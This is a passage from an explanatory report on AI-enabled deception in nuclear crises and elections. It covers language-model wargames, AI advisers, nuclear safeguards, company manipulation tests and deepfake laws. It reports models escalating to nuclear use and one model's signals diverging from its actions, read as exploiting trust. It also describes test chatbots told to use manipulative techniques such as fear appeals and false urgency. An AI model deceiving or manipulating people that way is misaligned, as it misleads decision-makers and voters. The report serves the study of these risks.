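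Researchers could test this directly by giving every team the same crisis, showing a random half of them a forged speech, and letting the teams ask for verification that arrives after a delay. Finding enough experts would be difficult. If the forged speech raised the share of teams recommending a nuclear alert from 5% to 15%, a study would need about 140 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At four or five people per team, that is about 1,100 to 1,400 experts. A game with 48 teams could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a jump from 5% to about 40%.

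### Language models as rival leaders

Language models are much easier to recruit. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

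On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do (the signal) and privately chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Signal matched action | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
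|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 29% | 7% |

In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. Strategic threats, which put the enemy's homeland at risk, appeared in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

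Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, which would resemble what CICERO did in *Diplomacy*.

That reading is less certain because Payne describes the rules in two ways. In one place, he writes that players must decide whether to trust a signal before they see the other side's action. Elsewhere, he explains that neither side sees the other's signal until the next turn, when the action is visible too. If the second description is right, a false signal could shape a model's reputation but couldn't mislead its opponent about the announced move.

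GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. In one game, it had often announced stronger action than it took, and Gemini cited this record when it predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 announced a large nuclear campaign that turn and launched it. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 intended its earlier bluffs to make Gemini expect restraint.

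The game then turned that campaign into all-out nuclear war through a rule meant to imitate accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, but never milder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out wars, both of them GPT-5.2's. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

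According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or something worse in at most 11% of its moves. Nuclear weapons could still be used in 95% of games because an average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. Headlines about the 95% figure made it sound as if the models used nuclear weapons at every opportunity.

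A bigger problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, and a side that gained enough territory won. For a real president, the damage from starting a nuclear war would outweigh the gain of a province.

### When a model's behaviour would matter

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data about models, not about the humans who would run a real crisis. Human experts bring professional habits and a sense of what their institutions would tolerate, and they can explain their choices afterwards. Models learn from published writing, which contains many theories about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and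 they rarely publish their private doubts. Panda and Reddie can't prove that these patterns in the writing made the models escalate, but this explanation is at least as plausible as a preference for nuclear war.

Human leaders also fear nuclear war in a way that models may not, as Payne acknowledges. His results therefore shouldn't much change estimates of how a president would respond to a forged speech.

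They would matter more if leaders relied on AI advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Those promises don't cover the use of AI to write briefings. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use AI for advice (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). In December 2025 the US defence department launched a platform of AI tools for its employees. Dumbacher cites research suggesting that people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output, even on national security.

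Jensen and colleagues tested something closer to advice by asking eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by experts. They collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

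The models were inconsistent. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. Two officers could therefore ask the same system the same question and get different advice, and each might take that advice as a considered judgment.

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. This made three of the models choose nuclear options more often. They always added the two ideas together, so the test can't separate their effects. The result still suggests that a fake intelligence report might sway an AI adviser just by putting an alarming sentence into the text it reads, and the leader might never see the report itself.

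### Would the checks hold?

Governments have protected their nuclear weapons against false alarms and false orders for decades, and most of those protections don't depend on spotting a deepfake. A cloned presidential voice can't launch an American missile, because crews need a coded order they can authenticate. Governments use satellites and radar to detect missiles, so they don't have to rely on videos of leaders. A hotline lets one government ask another what is happening, and trained staff can notice when a story makes no sense, as Petrov and Cardin did. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, similarly puts more hope in stronger institutions than in tools for detecting deepfakes.

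These protections make it very unlikely that a fake alone could cause an American nuclear launch. They are less reassuring when a fake arrives alongside an ambiguous alarm, or pushes a leader towards a conventional attack that then escalates. Authentication codes guard against a forged launch order, but they don't stop a fake from influencing a president's decision to give a real one.

Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, but days or weeks in other situations. Current US policy also lets the president wait to respond until after a nuclear weapon has hit the country. A longer crisis gives staff more time to expose a fake, but it also gives public anger more time to build, which Chesney and Citron feared would stop a government from backing down.

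Governments may also be unable to communicate during a crisis. Dumbacher writes that Washington has a hotline to Moscow but none to Beijing. Cyberattacks or fighting could damage existing links, and an impostor could exploit the confusion by calling through an informal one.

The checks also differ between countries. India and Pakistan share a border, so their missiles would arrive far sooner than one crossing an ocean. They stopped fighting in May 2025 after about four days despite a flood of fakes, so the Irregular Warfare Center goes too far when it describes their margin for error as already gone. Still, evidence about American safeguards is a poor guide to a country with fewer sensors and much less warning.

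AI could improve some of the checks. Software can compare several sets of data and detect that a supposed troop movement appears in only one of them. But Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation analyst quoted in Coda Story, warns that attackers can use the same techniques to improve their deceptions.

### Weighing a catastrophe without a base rate

There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so nobody can use past cases to estimate the risk of a forgery causing one, the way insurers do for house fires.

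The absence of such a war is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance were the same every year, then at 95% confidence the 81 years since 1945 would rule out only annual chances above about 3.6%. Deepfakes of leaders have circulated in wartime for only about four years, since the fake Zelensky speech, and four years without such a war rule out only annual chances above 53%. Payne adds that every past nuclear crisis ended without nuclear use, so the restraint people see in them may be partly luck.

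Another approach is to estimate each step separately. The numbers below are invented, and they show how much the answer depends on guesses.

| Step | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| A serious nuclear crisis happens in a given year | 20% | 20% |
| A relevant fake reaches decision-makers | 30% | 90% |
| The checks fail or come too late | 5% | 15% |
| The fake leads to nuclear war | 1% | 3% |
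| Annual chance of all four | 0.003% | 0.081% |

Each guess could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three, and tripling three of them makes the final risk 27 times larger. If the war killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 3,000 deaths a year on the lower guesses and 81,000 on the higher ones. Even the lower figure would justify a serious effort to prevent the war.

This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can multiply an enormous harm by a small made-up probability and demand action. A low estimate deserves more weight when evidence supports each step. Here the second step has some support, since impostors have reached senior officials and a minister answered a fake nuclear threat, but the last two steps have almost none. It would be reasonable to treat the danger as real but quite possibly very small, and to judge each safeguard by its cost and what else it protects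 against.

Hotlines and unannounced drills with forged messages look worthwhile on that basis. They cost little compared with a nuclear arsenal, and they would also help with ordinary misunderstandings and faulty sensors. Governments could use the drills to estimate how often their own checks fail, which is the most important figure that outsiders don't have.

To slow down a launch decision, Dumbacher suggests requiring presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike, or giving intelligence staff time to validate the information behind it. The United States can wait because enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. But a country with a small, vulnerable arsenal might fear losing it during the delay, so its leaders have more reason to act on a warning they haven't checked.

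Teaching leaders to distrust what they see is also risky. A president who has learned that any video might be fake could dismiss a rival's genuine offer to stand down, or a true warning that a missile had gone off course. A reliable way to verify messages would help whether a message is real or fake, whereas general suspicion helps only when it is fake.

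## Company tests and laws on harmful manipulation

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities they consider most dangerous in a model, how they test for them, and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The companies broadly agree that biological weapons belong in these frameworks, but they disagree about manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

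### Why the two companies decided differently

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models on persuasion. The highest grade, "Critical", was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Persuasion was still a risk category in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments before a summit in Paris.

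Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria but persuasion did not. It would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, which later exposed the Russian and Iranian false fronts.

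In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to provide part of the response to persuasive AI, but thought OpenAI had to do its part too. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to another change, the removal of required safety tests for fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). That matters for persuasion because extra training made chatbots much more persuasive in the large British study.

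Persuasion is clearly measurable, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people. It fits the last criterion less well, because opinions change gradually and the changes mostly fade within months. But an election result stays in force after the opinions behind it have faded, and Romania showed how damaging it is to undo one.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", likely resulting in severe harm. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, uses the same wording. Google still calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

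Google's reasoning is closer to OpenAI's than their opposite decisions suggest. Google advises against very costly security for manipulative models because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. The two companies seem to disagree mainly about whether a slow danger belongs in a framework for severe risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation either. In the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk but said it did not understand this ability well enough to make commitments about it. Version 3, from February 2026, set thresholds for other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. xAI does test for manipulation, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it with weapons and cybersecurity among the abilities the company assesses under its framework.

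### How Google tests a model

Google first used its test to decide whether it could release Gemini 3 Pro. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in Britain gave their opinion on a topic. Some then talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read cards with common arguments for or against. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and could sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

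Google compares chatbot users with card readers using an odds ratio. If 20% of card readers change sides, their odds of changing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If a third of chatbot users change sides, their odds are 0.5, and the odds ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2.

Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but was not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold or come near the lower "alert threshold" meant to give early warning. The report doesn't give a figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it. The comparison between the two models was also weak, because at most 421 people talked with each. A test of that size can reliably detect only a gap of about 10 percentage points or more in the share of people who change their minds.

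Google has since published a much larger set of results for the same model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investing and health supplements. The researchers added a third group, whose chatbot had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate people, and was told not to deceive them or invent information.

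An AI judge searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. Yet the two chatbots were about equally effective on public policy. Both did better than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to agree to sign a petition, but neither had a detectable effect on donations.

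Ordinary argument may therefore have caused most of the changes of mind. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, whether or not manipulation caused it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

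The chatbots were most effective on investing and least effective on health, where the chatbot that wasn't told to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on British volunteers is a poor guide to how a model would affect voters elsewhere.

Google was still testing for manipulation in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on manipulation, which includes testing by outside organisations. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) wrote that the company would next study audio, video, images and AI agents.

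For elections, the biggest gap is that Google's threshold covers only the manipulation of people who interact with the model. Akbulut and colleagues also did not assess AI as a tool for making deceptive content. The forged Šimečka recording and the Biden robocall would not count towards the threshold, however many votes they changed. A model could therefore pass Google's test even if it were ideal for running an influence operation.

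The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both kinds of misuse. It concluded that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. Outside experiments, it found documented cases of AI manipulation but no widespread use, though it noted that use might grow as models improve. The report came out in February, before the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, so its comparison with humans now understates how persuasive AI can be. Its cautious assessment of real-world manipulation still looks right after the field experiment on covert persuasion.

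### What European law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code's description of harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers", so in principle it covers elections and nuclear crises.

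Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. By signing, OpenAI promised European regulators that it would assess a risk it had dropped from its own framework. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code is one way to comply with the AI Act, whose duties bind developers whether they sign or not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

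Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned the sale or use of AI systems that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The requirement of significant harm makes the ban hard to apply to elections. A voter who picks a different candidate because of a chatbot has suffered no obvious harm, so a prosecutor would have to argue that many small distortions add up to a significant one. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they measure small effects on individuals.

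Under a separate part of the Act, companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU moved to give companies extra months to add the marks for generators already on the market.

AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The articles that Iranian operators placed with real editors would probably have qualified for that exception, and an AI label wouldn't have revealed that the journalists were invented.

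### American states and free speech

The United States has no federal law on AI in elections. Two bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, would have required labels, but Congress didn't pass them. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules, although it said that an existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies whatever technology someone uses. The federal ruling on AI voices applies only to phone calls.

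More than half of U.S. states had passed laws on political deepfakes by the end of 2025. Some require a disclaimer, and others ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates for a period before an election. These laws have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects many lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, partly because other people could expose the lie.

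Two California laws on deceptive election content failed in court. One banned the content, and the other made large platforms remove it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the ban, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both laws, ruling that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

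In January 2025, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law in its first court challenge, without ruling on whether it was constitutional. The judge found that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. Written testimony from one of the state's experts on misinformation cited studies that an AI had made up.

Narrower laws have a better chance in court. The Supreme Court has indicated that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about how and when to vote. Such a ban would cover a call like the one in New Hampshire, but it would do little about a fake of a candidate confessing to a crime. A court ruling on that kind of fake would also have to protect satire and decide what counts as deceptive in the last days of a campaign.

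### Do labels work?

Requiring a label is easier to defend in court than banning a message, but a label only helps if it changes how people respond. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels do so on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told a random third that an expert AI model had written it and another third that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

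The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of the people told that AI was the author believed it, but the label did not significantly change the messages' effect. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. If the label weakened the messages at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of their effect. However, older participants were persuaded less by messages labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written.

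Gallegos and colleagues used messages that were likely to stay persuasive even when labeled as AI-written. They corrected factual errors, chose subjects on which few people have firm views, and described the AI as an expert. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), however, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named AI as the author, and others in which labels made little difference.

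Labels seem to work better on pictures than on text. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and made people somewhat less willing to share the posts. The results probably differ from those of the text experiment because an argument for paying athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it, whereas a photograph of ballot stuffing is worthless as evidence if it was AI-generated. A labelling law is therefore a better answer to deepfakes than to persuasive chatbots.

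A labelling law still depends on the deceiver to add the label. Most of the AI adverts identified in the midterms had no disclaimer, even though their sponsors were mostly known groups. Earlier research cited in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that when only some false stories carry a warning, people become more likely to believe the ones without it. If the same happens with AI labels, a law that honest campaigns obey and foreign operators ignore could make the operators' fakes more convincing. Labels may have another drawback, because the study itself found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when they were true or written by humans.

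### A foreign operator with a downloaded model

Most of the rules would apply to somebody else or be impossible to enforce if an operator outside Europe and the United States ran an open-weight model on its own computers and used it to deceive voters in both places. Some of the groups exposed in September 2026 worked roughly like this.

| Rule | Who has to obey it | Likely effect on the operator |
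|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds and the EU code | The model's developer | None once the weights are public |
| Company usage policies and investigations | Customers of the company's own service | None, because the company can't see the model's use |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | Anyone whose AI output is used in the EU | Illegal, but the operator is out of reach |
| AI Act labelling duty | Developers and professional users | The operator can remove the marks and omit the label |
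| State deepfake laws | Whoever spreads the deepfake | None unless the state can identify and prosecute the operator |
| US rule on AI voices in calls | The caller | Small directly, but phone companies can trace and block the calls |

A developer's threshold could matter before release if crossing it led the company to keep the weights private. But the test would have to cover changes others could make to the model afterwards, such as the additions that brought a small open model level with GPT-4o in the British study. Google's framework also lets the company consider whether comparable models are already public, in which case releasing another adds little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. No Chinese developer was among the EU code's original signatories.

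Governments have more influence over the companies that carry the operator's messages. Phone carriers led investigators to New Hampshire's robocaller, and the EU can fine TikTok even if no one finds out who ran the campaign in Romania. Governments also have more influence over the firms that sell fake accounts, which some AI swarms would need. Measures aimed at these companies don't require proof of which model wrote a message, so they would also work against an operator that used no AI.
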